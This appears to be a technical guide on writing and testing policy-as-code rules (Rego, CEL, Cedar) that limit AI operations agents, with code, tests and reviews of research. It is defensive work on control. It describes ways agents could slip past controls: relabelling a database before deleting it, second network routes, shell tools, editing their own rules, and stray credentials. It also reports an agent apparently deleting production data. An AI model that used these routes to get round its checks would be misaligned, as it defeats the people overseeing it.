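
### What each engine receives, and its defaults

| | Rego on a plan | CEL at admission | Cedar at the gateway |
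|---|---|---|---|
| Main input | Proposed changes, with settings before and after | Stored object, new object and caller | Caller, tool name and arguments |
| Important gap | The proposer's identity, and values not yet known | Later deletions that this one sets off | The database's actual labels and state |
| No rule matches | `deny` is empty, so the pipeline continues | The request continues | The gateway refuses the call |
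| Several rules match | Any message stops the pipeline | Every policy with a `Deny` binding must accept | Any `forbid` overrides every `permit` |
| The first version reads a missing label or argument | No message, so the change goes ahead | Error, so the server rejects the request | Error, so Cedar ignores the `forbid` |

An admission policy cannot grant access, because Kubernetes checks the caller's permissions before the policy runs. Cedar policies can grant access, and Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. The broad `permit` in the first version removes most of that protection.

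OPA lets the policy's author choose the default. Its tutorial denies plans by default (`default authz := false`) and approves a plan only if its score is below 30 and it does not touch IAM, AWS's permission system. Deleting a server adds 10 points, for example, and deleting a group of automatically scaled servers adds 100. The tutorial assigns no points to databases, so a plan that only deleted a production database would score zero and pass. The IAM test also misses changes, because it looks for a resource type named exactly `aws_iam`, while Terraform uses longer names such as `aws_iam_role`. A team that copied the tutorial could believe it had a strict default when almost any database change would pass.

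A `deny` set can also be empty because the rule reads the wrong path. In HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, the plan is under `input.plan`, as the sample in HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform* shows. The first Rego rule would find no `resource_changes` at the path it reads, so it would pass every plan. The corrected version below rejects any input without that list.

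### Four inputs that defeat the first version

Terraform cannot change some database settings in place, so it replaces the database, which usually means deleting it and creating an empty one. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* lists the actions for a replacement as `["delete", "create"]` or `["create", "delete"]`. Neither list equals `["delete"]`, so the first rule would let Terraform destroy the data in `orders-old`. The rule should instead test `"delete" in rc.change.actions`, which HashiCorp suggests because it would also recognise any new combination that included a deletion. The sample for HCP Terraform overlooks the creation in a replacement. It checks a database's size only when the action list is exactly "no-op", "create" or "update", so a replacement of the wrong size would not be caught.

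Because the rule depends on the environment label, an agent could relabel a production database as staging in one plan and delete it in the next. The team should therefore refuse the relabelling too, even when Terraform won't know the new label until it applies the plan. A helper, `still_production`, holds only when the new label is known to be `production`, and the rule refuses the update whenever the helper does not hold. Testing `rc.change.after.tags_all.environment != "production"` instead would miss a label that comes from a resource Terraform has yet to create. Terraform leaves that label out of `after`, which holds the planned settings, and marks it in a separate field, `after_unknown`. In Rego, a comparison with a missing value is undefined, so the rule would produce no message and the plan would pass. Kubernetes has both the old and new objects at admission, so a second policy for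 updates can compare their labels directly.

The third input is a database with no environment label. The Rego rule finds nothing to compare and allows the deletion. In Kubernetes the missing label causes an error, and `failurePolicy: Fail` turns the error into a rejection. With `Ignore`, the deletion would go ahead. OKD, a distribution of Kubernetes, documents the same choice for errors in match conditions. The safer rule treats a database as production unless its label shows otherwise. In CEL, the condition becomes:

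```yaml
  - expression: >-
      has(oldObject.metadata.labels) &&
      'environment' in oldObject.metadata.labels &&
      oldObject.metadata.labels['environment'] in ['staging', 'development']
```

The first two lines check that the label exists, and the third accepts only two values. An unlabelled database now gets a clear refusal instead of an error.

Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error. According to its documentation, if an application had 100 working policies and the 101st contained an error, refusing on error could block every request. Applications can inspect the reported errors and make a different decision. But ignoring errors means that a missing argument can remove the ban in a `forbid` policy. Testing for the argument with `context.input has environment` prevents the error, but if the ban applies only when the argument is present, a call without it still passes.

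Even a complete set of arguments would not settle the matter, because the agent fills them in. An agent that mistakes production for staging, as the PocketOS agent apparently did, would send `staging`, and the `forbid` would not apply. AgentCore's policies cannot look up the database's real label, since the resource in each request is the gateway. The team can instead create a separate deletion tool whose credential reaches only staging databases, and ban the general one:

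```cedar
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action in [
    AgentCore::Action::"DatabaseTool___describe_database",
    AgentCore::Action::"StagingTool___delete_database"
  ],
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
);

forbid(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"DatabaseTool___delete_database",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
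);
```

The `permit` now lists the tools that agents may use, so the gateway blocks the general deletion tool by default. The `forbid` still blocks it if somebody later adds a broader `permit`.

The last input is a database inside a larger resource. Terraform can manage a CloudFormation stack, a group of AWS resources that a single template defines. If an agent deletes the stack, the plan shows the deletion of the stack but not of the database inside it. If the agent removes the database from the template, the plan shows only an update. The corrected Rego file therefore refuses both kinds of change to stacks, unless the stack has a staging or development label:

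```rego
package agents.terraform

databases := {"aws_db_instance", "aws_rds_cluster"}
containers := {"aws_cloudformation_stack"}

non_production(rc) if {
    rc.change.before.tags_all.environment in {"staging", "development"}
}

still_production(rc) if {
    rc.change.after.tags_all.environment == "production"
}

deny contains "no list of changes in the input" if {
    not input.resource_changes
}

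deny contains msg if {
    some rc in input.resource_changes
    rc.type in databases
    "delete" in rc.change.actions
    not non_production(rc)
    msg := sprintf("%s: database deletion", [rc.address])
}

deny contains msg if {
    some rc in input.resource_changes
    rc.type in databases
    "update" in rc.change.actions
    not non_production(rc)
    not still_production(rc)
    msg := sprintf("%s: label is not known to stay production", [rc.address])
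}

deny contains msg if {
    some rc in input.resource_changes
    rc.type in containers
    some action in rc.change.actions
    action in {"update", "delete"}
    not non_production(rc)
    msg := sprintf("%s: change to a group that may hold a database", [rc.address])
}
```

The two sets at the top list the resource types to protect, and the two helpers test the old and new labels. The four `deny` rules cover a missing plan, a deletion, a relabelling and a change to a stack. As a side effect, an agent can update an unlabelled database only if the same update labels it `production`, so a person has to apply any other label.

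The Kubernetes equivalent of the stack is a namespace. Deleting a namespace also deletes the databases in it, but a Kubernetes controller makes the requests to delete them under its own identity, so the match condition on agents doesn't apply. The team can add namespaces to the policy's resource rules and label each namespace as strictly as the most important database in it. The gateway already refuses a tool that deletes stacks, because that tool isn't on the new `permit`'s list.

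The Rego file still works only if somebody thought of every resource type that can contain a database. A stricter version would list the types agents may delete and refuse all other deletions. No version covers a change that never appears in a plan (see "Actions the policy engine never sees").

### Tests, replay and automated analysis

Each of the four inputs should become a unit test, which runs the rule on a made-up input and compares the decision with the expected one. This test covers the replacement:

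```rego
package agents.terraform_test

import data.agents.terraform

test_replacement_denied if {
    plan := {"resource_changes": [{
        "address": "aws_db_instance.orders_old",
        "type": "aws_db_instance",
        "change": {
            "actions": ["delete", "create"],
            "before": {"tags_all": {"environment": "production"}},
            "after": {"tags_all": {"environment": "production"}}
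        }
    }]}
    count(terraform.deny) == 1 with input as plan
}
```

The `import` line loads the rules, `plan` holds the made-up input, and the last line substitutes `plan` for the real input and expects exactly one message. The command `opa test` runs every rule whose name starts with `test_`. The team also needs tests for changes that should pass, such as the deletion of a staging database, because a rule that refused everything would pass every test that expects a refusal. However, made-up inputs can repeat the author's mistake. A test written for OPA's tutorial with the type `aws_iam` would pass, while a test using input from a real plan would fail.

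In a replay, the team runs a new version of the rule on last month's stored plans or tool calls and reviews every decision that changed. Replay is good for finding legitimate work that the rule would block, but it needs a log with full arguments, and it cannot show what an agent would have done after a refusal. The log may also lack rare events. If no agent replaced a database last month, replay will not reveal that the rule misses replacements.

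AgentCore can run a similar check on live traffic. In `LOG_ONLY` mode, the gateway records each decision without enforcing it, and AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends testing in this mode before switching to `ENFORCE`. The API requires the customer to choose a mode, but an alpha version of AWS's library for defining infrastructure in code uses `LOG_ONLY` by default. If a team uses that library without setting the mode, the gateway logs forbidden calls but doesn't block them.

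Cedar also supports automated analysis, which covers inputs that nobody has tried. For a request $x$, let $p_i(x)$ mean that `permit` policy $i$ evaluates to true, and let $f_j(x)$ mean the same for `forbid` policy $j$. Cedar's decision is then

$$\text{allow}(x) = \Big(\bigvee_i p_i(x)\Big) \wedge \neg\Big(\bigvee_j f_j(x)\Big)$$

so at least one `permit` must hold and no `forbid` may hold. A unit test evaluates this formula for one request. The analysis leaves $x$ open and looks for any request that would make the formula, or one policy's condition, true. If there is none, it has proved that the policies refuse everything or that the condition is impossible. According to AWS, the analysis finds policies that grant or deny everything and policies with impossible conditions. AWS has separately proved that the Cedar program that combines policies refuses by default, lets `forbid` override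 `permit`, and gives the same decision in any order.

AWS's *Policy create and update* explains that AgentCore always checks a new policy against the tool schema. It also compares the policy with all the existing ones to check whether it is too broad or too strict, but only if the customer selects `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`. That setting would probably have flagged the first version's `permit` for every tool.

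These proofs don't check whether a rule does what its author meant. If someone types `"prodution"` in the `when` clause, the analysis finds no fault because a request could contain that string, but the ban no longer covers production. The same `forbid` with no exceptions may be what one team wants and a serious mistake for another. To check that the rule enforces the original prohibition, someone would have to state the prohibition as a formula too, and in AgentCore that formula could refer to the `environment` argument but not to the real database.

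### Evidence from open-source projects

In *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (2026), Foalem, Khomh and colleagues examined who uses these languages and for what. They searched Google in March 2025 for policy-as-code tools, found 28, and kept the nine that were open source and mainly intended for policies. They then searched GitHub for projects with files in those tools' formats. After removing duplicates and projects that were inactive or had little following, they had 399 repositories containing 12,152 policy files.

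OPA accounted for 62% of the files and appeared in 29% of the repositories, while Cedar accounted for 1% and appeared in 4%. About 85% of the projects used only one of the nine tools. The largest group of projects, 37%, was documentation, tutorials and demonstrations, and another 32% were developer toolkits. Only 17% were for automating infrastructure.

To find out what the rules did, the researchers had GPT-4o mini classify a sample of 373 files, and two people reviewed the results. Security rules made up 65.4% and compliance rules 21.3%. In a pilot of 111 files, the model often invented categories that were too narrow, such as "Resource Paths", or used overlapping ones interchangeably. The researchers report that 95 of its labels needed at most minor changes and 18 needed substantial discussion, although these add up to 113, not 111. They could not classify 28 files because the code was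 incomplete.

The study measured use and purpose, not whether the rules block what they were meant to block. It also covers only public projects, while the rules that protect a company's production databases are usually private. Its most relevant finding for operations agents may be the large share of teaching material. Engineers looking for an example to copy, and language models trained on public code, will often encounter rules that weren't written for production.

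### Rules written by language models

AgentCore can use a language model to draft a policy from an English sentence. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how the service generates candidate policies, validates them against the tool schema and runs automated analysis. AWS claims that this feedback significantly improves accuracy, but its account gives no figures.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tested a similar process in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. They work for Sondera, which publishes software for enforcing policies on agents. Their system first builds a Cedar schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools. A generator, Gemini 3 Pro, then writes policies from the agent's instructions and a policy document. A "hard critic" uses Cedar's software to check for syntax errors, invented names, contradictions and rules that can never take effect.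 It returns any errors to the generator for up to three more attempts. A "soft critic", made up of two Gemini 2.5 Flash models, assesses whether the code matches the meaning of the text.

The test used an 88-rule policy and an agent that works with medical records. Hong and colleagues had created the policy with GPT-5.2 for an earlier study and had written code by hand for 23 of its rules. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs from that study through their Cedar policies and counted the runs in which Cedar would have refused at least one call. The table covers the runs that already had the handwritten code for those 23 rules in place. The last row is the first row minus the second.

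| Runs Cedar would have blocked | Ordinary tasks | Adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 167 of 300 | 42 of 49 |
| Runs that tried to change a record | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |
| Runs that did not | 82 of 214 | 10 of 17 |

Mondl and colleagues conclude that their policies cover much more of the document than the handwritten rules do. The policies do refuse more, but the ordinary tasks were harmless requests, and Cedar would have blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record. A single rule banning every change would have blocked all 86. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and the user to confirm before any change. The refusals may follow the document faithfully, but the block rate doesn't show whether a rule is faithful or far too strict.

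The last row raises the same concern. The paper says runs without a change cannot be blocked, yet by its own figures Cedar would have blocked 38% of the ordinary ones. Some rules also restrict reading, and one of these, a limit on query size, fired 139 times. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how much work the agent could still complete, but they warn that overly narrow policies can make an agent so much less useful that developers switch the protection off.

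To make the comparison with Hong and colleagues fair, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 convert extra constraints from the earlier study's program code into Cedar. These rules, which did not come from the policy document, produced 917 of the 2,758 refusals by individual rules, about a third. Four of the document's eight sections produced no Cedar rules because they concern matters such as tone and clinical reasoning, which Cedar cannot evaluate.

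The published rules also contain an error that the hard critic would not catch. The rule on confirmation first tests whether session information exists. If that information is missing, the `forbid` does not apply, and a base policy that permits everything lets the change through. Mondl and colleagues describe their enforcement as fail-closed, which is true when the engine fails but not when session information is missing. The code is valid and consistent, so only someone who asked what should happen without that information would notice the gap.

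A language model can save a team much of the work of learning three syntaxes, but the team should decide what the rule must do before the model writes it. For the database rule, the people responsible for the data could list the expected decisions in plain words: block replacing a production database, block deleting an unlabelled database, and allow deleting a staging database. The team can turn that list into unit tests and accept the model's draft only when it passes them all.

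## Actions the policy engine never sees

A gateway can apply a perfect rule against production deletions and still fail to prevent one, because it can refuse only the requests it receives. Coverage is the share of an agent's consequential actions that reach an enforcement point before they take effect:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A_{\text{checked}}|}{|A|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions that the organisation wants its rules to govern, and $A_{\text{checked}}$ is the subset that reaches an enforcement point. Complete mediation means 100% coverage.

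Suppose an agent attempts ten forbidden deletions in a year. Eight go through the gateway, which refuses them all. The other two go straight to the provider with a credential that permits them, and each deletes a database. The rule passed every unit test and never produced a wrong decision, but its coverage of deletions, the share of attempts that went through the gateway, was only 80%. The gateway's log holds only the eight refusals, so the team needs the provider's log to find the other two. The team should also calculate coverage separately for each kind of action, because thousands of restarts sent through the gateway would keep overall coverage high even if a few deletions bypassed it.

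### Measuring coverage

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as calling a tool server over HTTP, starting a program, opening a network connection directly or handing a job to a scheduler. They then worked out which of these paths a control could check from each of eight positions.

| Position of the control | Paths always checked, of 15 | What the control can read |
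|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | The full request |
| Same gateway, direct network connections blocked | 1 | The full request |
| Gateway for all tool servers, direct connections blocked | 3 | The full request |
| Permission check in the agent software | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Permission check plus HTTP gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
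| Policy engine in the agent software | 5 | Argument values |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles nearly every operation on a file, a process or the network, so a control there can cover the most paths. But it has the least information about each action. If an agent deleted the `orders-old` database, a kernel control might record a connection to the provider's address, but not the deletion or which database it affected. Only a kernel control can cover five of the 15 paths, so using a gateway as well as a check in the agent software would still miss those five.

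To test these predictions, the researchers replayed a fixed list of 15 actions, with no model choosing what to do. They ran all eight arrangements on an agent program called Pi, then repeated the basic gateway arrangement on another, OpenClaw, and got the same result. Software compared the control's own log with a record from a separate sensor in the kernel and classed each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. "Prevented" means that something other than the policy, such as a network filter, blocked the action. Before each run, the researchers sent a request that the policy had to refuse, and they began only when the refusal appeared in the log, because a control that was still starting up could have looked like one with poor coverage.

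A gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Pi's own permission check, used together, checked all seven tool calls on the list but none of the other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials. ActPlane, a kernel control, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls, because it checks a channel only where its developers have attached a check.

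Each arrangement therefore covered 7 of the 15 actions (47%), but together they covered 14. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers but did not run this combination.

The 47% does not estimate coverage for agents in general, because the researchers chose the actions. Those actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is based on analysis rather than measurement. An action counted as "checked" if it reached a control, whether or not the control made the right decision.

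The table's eight positions also leave out one that is important for an operations agent, the cloud provider's own permission check. That check receives a deletion request however the request left the agent's machine. A team that gives its agent a narrow role at the provider will therefore have better coverage of cloud changes than the table suggests.

A team can use the same method without the researchers' software by running a harmless version of each consequential operation in a test environment, then comparing the policy engine's decisions with the provider's log.

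### A second route to the same resource

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between AI applications and the programs that offer tools, called MCP servers. Some servers run remotely and communicate over HTTP, so a team can route their traffic through a gateway. Others run on the agent's machine and exchange messages with it directly, so those messages bypass an HTTP gateway unless the team reroutes them.

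Local servers are common. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in the official registry on 22 August 2026, of which 43.6% offered only local installation. The registry lists what developers have published, so these figures don't measure what companies use. When Afsar tried to start 400 randomly chosen local servers, 37.5% failed.

Millstone and colleagues say that a team using their gateway must either block any path the gateway cannot interpret or govern it separately. Hiding a tool from the agent's list is not enough if the agent can still call it. Podala Narasimha applies this to Kubernetes by giving the agent no network connection to the API server. Only the tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials for changing the cluster. Admission rules are a backup, because the API server applies them even to requests that bypass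 the gateway.

A defender can test for a second route by trying to connect from the agent's environment to each control plane and confirming that every attempt fails. The defender should also search that environment for stray credentials, because the PocketOS agent reached Railway's API with a token from an unrelated file.

### A shell behind one tool name

A policy engine can distinguish `describe_database` from `delete_database` by name. If the agent has a tool called `run_command`, which passes any text to a shell, both operations have the same tool name. A rule based on tool names must allow both or neither. A rule could search the text of the command, but a script's effect may be unknown until it runs.

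In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers and found that 5.0% mainly ran terminal commands. They used GPT-4o to suggest categories from the tools' descriptions, then reviewed them. The terminal tools appeared on several types of server, so a team that inspected only its developer tools could miss some.

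MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but a gateway cannot rely on these labels. Afsar found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools on randomly chosen servers had no safety labels. Shi and colleagues found none on 82.5% of the tools in their sample. Where a label exists, the server's developer wrote it, and it's possible that nobody has checked it.

Kubernetes has a similar problem with `pods/exec`, the permission to run commands inside a running container. Admission control can refuse the request that opens a session, but it does not check the commands the agent runs during the session. Podala Narasimha withholds this permission from agents and runs the scripts they write in an isolated environment with no Kubernetes credential and, normally, no access to outside networks.

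According to Millstone and colleagues, the underlying limitation is that a gateway can govern only what reaches it as typed data (structured fields with a known meaning). To test for this, a defender can list every tool that accepts a free-form command, script or query, then send each one two harmless commands with different effects, such as listing files and creating an empty file. If the policy engine's log shows the same operation for both, the team should replace the tool with narrower ones or confine it.

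### Requests that admission control skips

Kubernetes runs admission control on requests that create, change or delete objects, and on a few special requests such as opening a connection to a container. According to the Kubernetes documentation, admission controllers "do not (and cannot) block requests to read" objects. An admission rule against reading production passwords would therefore never run, and an agent that read a password could gain another route to a database.

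The Kubernetes permission system, role-based access control (RBAC), does cover reads, so that is where a team has to refuse them. An administrator can check an agent's permissions with this command:

```
kubectl auth can-i get secrets \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:ops-agents:db-agent \
  --namespace=production
```

The answer should be "no". The administrator should repeat the check with `list` and `watch`, because these operations also return the contents of Secrets.

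Some changes escape admission rules too, because each policy applies only to the types of object it lists. The threat catalogue from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, includes policies that omit resources, namespaces or API paths. The sample policy from Podala Narasimha is meant to stop agents from deleting workloads, according to its error message, but it lists only Deployments and StatefulSets, two of several workload types in Kubernetes. The API server would not apply it when an agent deletes a Job or a storage volume. A defender can find such omissions by listing every type of object the agent's role can change and checking that some policy lists each one.

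### Accounts outside organisation-wide rules

AWS states that service control policies (SCPs), its organisation-wide limits, do not affect service-linked roles, which its own services use to act in a customer's account. If an agent's request leads a service to make a change under its service-linked role, the SCP does not restrict that change. Deleting a namespace in Kubernetes creates the same problem.

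SCPs also do not restrict the organisation's management account, so a team should not run an agent there.

A team can look for changes that an SCP did not restrict by searching CloudTrail for changes that service-linked roles made during an agent's test run. Many will be routine. If the agent should not be able to cause one of them, the team can deny the agent permission to make the request that led to it.

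### Checks that fail open

Kubernetes can ask an external policy service for a decision through a webhook, which is a call from the API server to another program. groundcover's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers* explains that if the service does not answer within a set time, the API server applies the webhook's failure policy. As with errors in an admission policy, this is either `Fail` or `Ignore`. With `Ignore`, more requests can go unchecked when the cluster is overloaded, which may also be when an operations agent is making the most changes.

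Administrators may choose `Ignore` because, with `Fail`, a broken policy service blocks every change it is supposed to check, possibly including its own repair. A team can limit this risk by using `Fail` only on a separate webhook for agents' requests, so engineers can still repair the cluster by hand.

The gateway that Millstone and colleagues describe refuses a call if it cannot establish the agent's identity, load the policy or evaluate it. A defender should test each of these failures rather than rely on the setting's name. In a test cluster, the defender can stop the policy service, send a request that the policy forbids, and confirm that the request fails, then repeat the test with the service responding too slowly. The test should also cover settings that record a decision without enforcing it, such as AgentCore's `LOG_ONLY` mode.

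### Replies without a schema

A gateway that checks every request may still be unable to control what the agent learns from the reply. Suppose a tool returns a database's name, status and password in separate fields. If the gateway has an output schema that describes those fields, it can remove the password and pass on the rest. If the tool instead returns a paragraph of text containing the password, the gateway has to rely on a pattern search, which may miss it.

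Millstone and colleagues cite a count by Shi and colleagues, in which only 234 of 1,856 tools (12.6%) declared an output schema. Shi's team searched GitHub for MCP servers, ranked the results by stars and screened them by hand, excluding servers that generate their tool definitions while running. Their program then connected to each server and collected the descriptions it offered. The sample therefore represents popular open-source servers, not companies' private ones.

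Requests are much better specified than responses. All 1,856 tools declared an input schema, and Afsar found no serious errors in the input schemas of the 2,766 tools in the random sample. The gap exists partly because MCP had no output schemas until a revision in mid-2025.

Millstone and colleagues give two remedies. The server's developers can add a schema, or the team can put software in front of the server that supplies one and keeps it consistent with what the server returns. A gateway should also compare each reply with the schema and withhold any that does not match.

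A defender can test the filter by putting a unique, harmless value in a protected field of a test system and asking the agent to read the record. If the value appears in the agent's trace, the filter has failed.

### Rules that the agent can edit

An operations agent often has permission to edit configurations, and the rules that limit it are configurations too. If it can change those rules, it can remove its own limits, either by mistake or by following injected instructions. The solution is separation of duties, where people and programs other than the agent maintain its controls, using credentials it cannot use.

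| The agent must not be able to change | Because it could | Who changes it instead |
|---|---|---|
| The rule repository and its deployment pipeline | Weaken a rule before it takes effect | A pipeline with its own credential, after a person's review |
| Policy objects and bindings in the control plane | Delete or disable a rule | The same pipeline |
| Its own role and permissions boundary | Give itself more access | Identity administrators |
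| The gateway's settings and the network rules | Turn off enforcement or open a second route | The platform team |
| Logging settings and log storage | Hide an action | The security team, from a separate account |

The agent can still propose a rule change, but someone else must approve it. The person who gave the agent its task should not be the only reviewer, since the rule may be blocking that task. Teams that keep their rules in the same repository as their infrastructure files should check who can merge changes, because an agent that can merge a server configuration may also be able to merge a rule change.

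In an AWS organisation, for instance, the permission to disable service control policies (SCPs) needs particular protection, because disabling them makes AWS detach every SCP at once. AWS's *SCPs and RCPs for projects* describes a stricter separation, currently available to a limited number of customers, in which AWS manages the SCPs and people working on a project cannot change them. One of these SCPs prevents people working on the project from closing the account.

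Until recently, a Kubernetes account with broad permissions could delete any admission policy, and no other admission policy could stop it. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* calls this the "self-protection gap". The API server does not apply ordinary admission policies to changes in admission settings, because a faulty policy could otherwise block its own repair.

Kubernetes (2026) introduced a remedy in version 1.36. Administrators can store policies in files on the API server's disk, and the server loads them before it accepts any requests. Nobody can view or change these file-based policies through the API, and they can block changes to ordinary admission policies. Administrators fix a faulty file-based policy by editing its file.

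The example in the documentation protects every admission policy that carries a certain label. It reads the label from the stored object, so it also blocks attempts to remove it. Teams should copy this version rather than the one in the announcement, which omits mutating admission policies (those that alter requests) and their bindings.

The feature was off by default in version 1.36, and Kubernetes (2026) promoted it from alpha to beta in version 1.37, released on 26 August. It does nothing until an administrator supplies the files, and it has some practical limits:

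- Each API server loads its own files, so a cluster with several servers could apply different rules on each. Kubernetes publishes a hash of the files that administrators can compare.
- An invalid file prevents the server from starting. If someone introduces an error while the server is running, the server keeps the old rules, so a team may wrongly believe that a new rule applies.
- On managed Kubernetes services, the cloud provider controls the API server's settings, and customers may have to wait for it to offer the feature.
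- The files are only as safe as the system that delivers them. Kubernetes suggests several methods, including ConfigMaps, which are objects that people edit through a Kubernetes API. The agent must not have permission to edit those either.

A defender can test the separation by using the agent's credential in a test environment to try a trivial change to each item in the table, such as adding a tag or a comment. Every attempt should fail.

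### Controls that stop working after routine changes

Controls that provide good coverage when a team installs them can lose it through ordinary maintenance. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in five released agent programs and a main sample of 14 plugins, some of which check the agent's actions.

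One of the programs, DeepSeek Harness, runs its plugins' checks in order and stops at the first one that returns a decision. The researchers installed a policy plugin, which applies rules, and an approval plugin, which asks a person. They put the policy plugin first and confirmed that it evaluated a file edit. Then they followed its documentation to switch it from observing to enforcing, which reloaded the plugin and moved it behind the approval plugin. When the operator approved an edit that the policy prohibited, the program made the edit without checking the policy. In each run, the policy plugin evaluated none of the five test edits made after the switch.

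Turning the approval plugin off and on again restored the correct order, and the policy evaluated all five edits. The next switch broke the order again. The settings and active plugins were the same in the working and broken runs, so an administrator could not have told them apart by reading the configuration.

The usual signs that a system is working did not reveal the fault either. Both plugins were active, and the policy plugin still blocked a forbidden read. When five AI models chose their own actions, the policy evaluated all 28 of their reads and none of their 28 edits. In another test, a model's code passed all 390 of a project's tests, although the policy had evaluated none of the model's 19 relevant actions after the switch. A test like the one in *guardscope*, which confirms one refusal before each run, would have passed here if the refused request had been a read.

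In OpenCode, another agent program, a saved approval let a prohibited edit bypass the policy check. Answering "always" to a permission request created a standing permission for edits. The policy plugin reviewed only requests that still needed approval, as its documentation said, so the next edit went ahead without review. When operators answered "once", the plugin checked every later edit. Revoking the saved permission also restored the check.

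A routine change can also make a plugin lose information it needs. The Airlock plugin tracks whether the agent has read untrusted material, and in this test it was set to refuse edits if the agent had. When the researchers changed only where Airlock sent its logs, the program reloaded the plugin. The new copy had no record of the untrusted material and allowed an edit it should have refused.

Some repairs worked for one operation but not another. For example, a version of the policy plugin that changed mode without reloading kept its place in the plugin order during the switch, but was still in the wrong place after a fresh start. Asking for approval only after all the plugins had run was more reliable, and the policy then evaluated every edit in the tests, before and after the switch. This would still fail if a plugin ahead of the policy ended the sequence early.

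Xia and colleagues chose cases likely to expose such faults, and the DeepSeek Harness releases were developer previews, so the results show that these losses occur but not how often. The tests also involved file edits rather than changes to live infrastructure. A gateway outside the agent software would not depend on plugin order, but updates and configuration changes could also break its connection to the agent's actions.

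After every update, restart, mode change or newly saved approval, a team should send one harmless but forbidden request for each kind of action it wants to control, including reads, changes and deletions. It should look for the policy engine's decision on each request, because a request can fail without the engine having blocked it.

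## Permitted actions that still do harm

Suppose an online shop runs on six web servers, and an agent has the job of cutting the hosting bill. The gateway's only rule for this job is that each request may take only one server out of service. At 02:00 the agent removes a server, finds that the shop still works, and removes another. By 02:30 it has removed all six and the shop is down. The gateway applied its rule correctly to every request.

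Better coverage would not have prevented this outage, because the rule considers each request alone. The team needs a stateful rule, one whose answer also depends on earlier events or on the present state of the system. Here it could set a minimum number of healthy servers, $m$, and a maximum number of removals per hour, $k$. Let $h$ be the number of healthy servers in service, $p$ the number of removals that the gateway has allowed but that $h$ does not yet reflect, and $u$ the number it has allowed in the past hour. The gateway should allow another removal only if

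$$h - p - 1 \ge m \quad \text{and} \quad u < k$$

With $m = 4$ and $k = 3$, the agent can remove two servers. A third removal would leave three, so the gateway refuses it. In Cedar, the rule looks like this:

```cedar
forbid(
  principal,
  action == Action::"remove_server",
  resource
) when {
  context.healthy - context.pending <= context.minimum ||
  context.removed_last_hour >= 3
};
```

The two limits prevent different mistakes. With only the hourly limit, the agent could remove three servers just before 03:00 and the other three soon after. With only the minimum, it could remove all six within minutes if the hosting platform automatically replaced each one, because the number in service would stay near six. The new servers might start without the data they need to respond quickly.

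### Keeping a trusted count

Cedar stores nothing between requests, so the gateway has to supply all four figures without taking any from the agent. It should read the number of healthy servers from the control plane when it makes the decision, because servers also crash and engineers remove them by hand. If a figure is missing, the gateway itself must reject the call, because Cedar would skip the `forbid` policy.

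The gateway should keep its count of recent removals in a log that survives a restart. A counter held only in memory would go back to zero, just as the Airlock plugin lost its record when it reloaded. A removal that is retried should count only once. If the provider never replies, the gateway should count the removal as done until it has checked the server.

The team must also decide whether to set the limit per agent or for the whole shop. If each agent may remove two servers an hour, three agents can remove all six between them in an hour. The limit should therefore apply to the shop's total, whichever agent sends the request.

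Concurrent requests cause a subtler error. Suppose five servers are healthy and two agents each ask to remove one at the same time. If the gateway checks both requests before recording either, it calculates each time that four servers would remain. It allows both, and three remain. To prevent this, the gateway must handle requests that affect the same count one at a time, recording each allowed removal in $p$ before checking the next request. Millstone and colleagues require this for any rule that depends on history. If several copies of a gateway share the work, they need a common store for the count and should refuse removals when they cannot reach it.

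Stateful rules are only partly available. The prototype that Millstone and colleagues released includes a design for cumulative limits but does not implement them, although they say their production system does. They report that Amazon Bedrock AgentCore offers temporal policies, which can use earlier events and totals over a period.

Counting actions catches repetition, but harm can also come from a combination of different actions. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that opens a firewall, widens a role, rolls back a service and exports its logs. Each step may be reasonable on its own, but together they could expose customer data. A rule can stop such a sequence only if someone anticipated the combination.

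### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches one run of a program and can intervene only by stopping the program. A gateway that refuses calls is a monitor of this kind.

Such a monitor may use the whole history of the run. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in the state "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and blocks every later message. An operations team could use the same two states to ban external network calls after an agent reads customer data.

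The limits follow from what the monitor cannot observe, which is the future and any other run that might have happened. Let $\sigma$ be a run and $\hat P(\sigma)$ mean that the run is acceptable. A policy that a monitor can enforce must meet three conditions:

- The policy judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
- No later step can repair a violation. If $\tau$ is a partial run and $\hat P(\tau)$ is false, then $\hat P(\tau\sigma)$ is false for every continuation $\sigma$. The monitor has to stop the program at $\tau$, since the run might end there.
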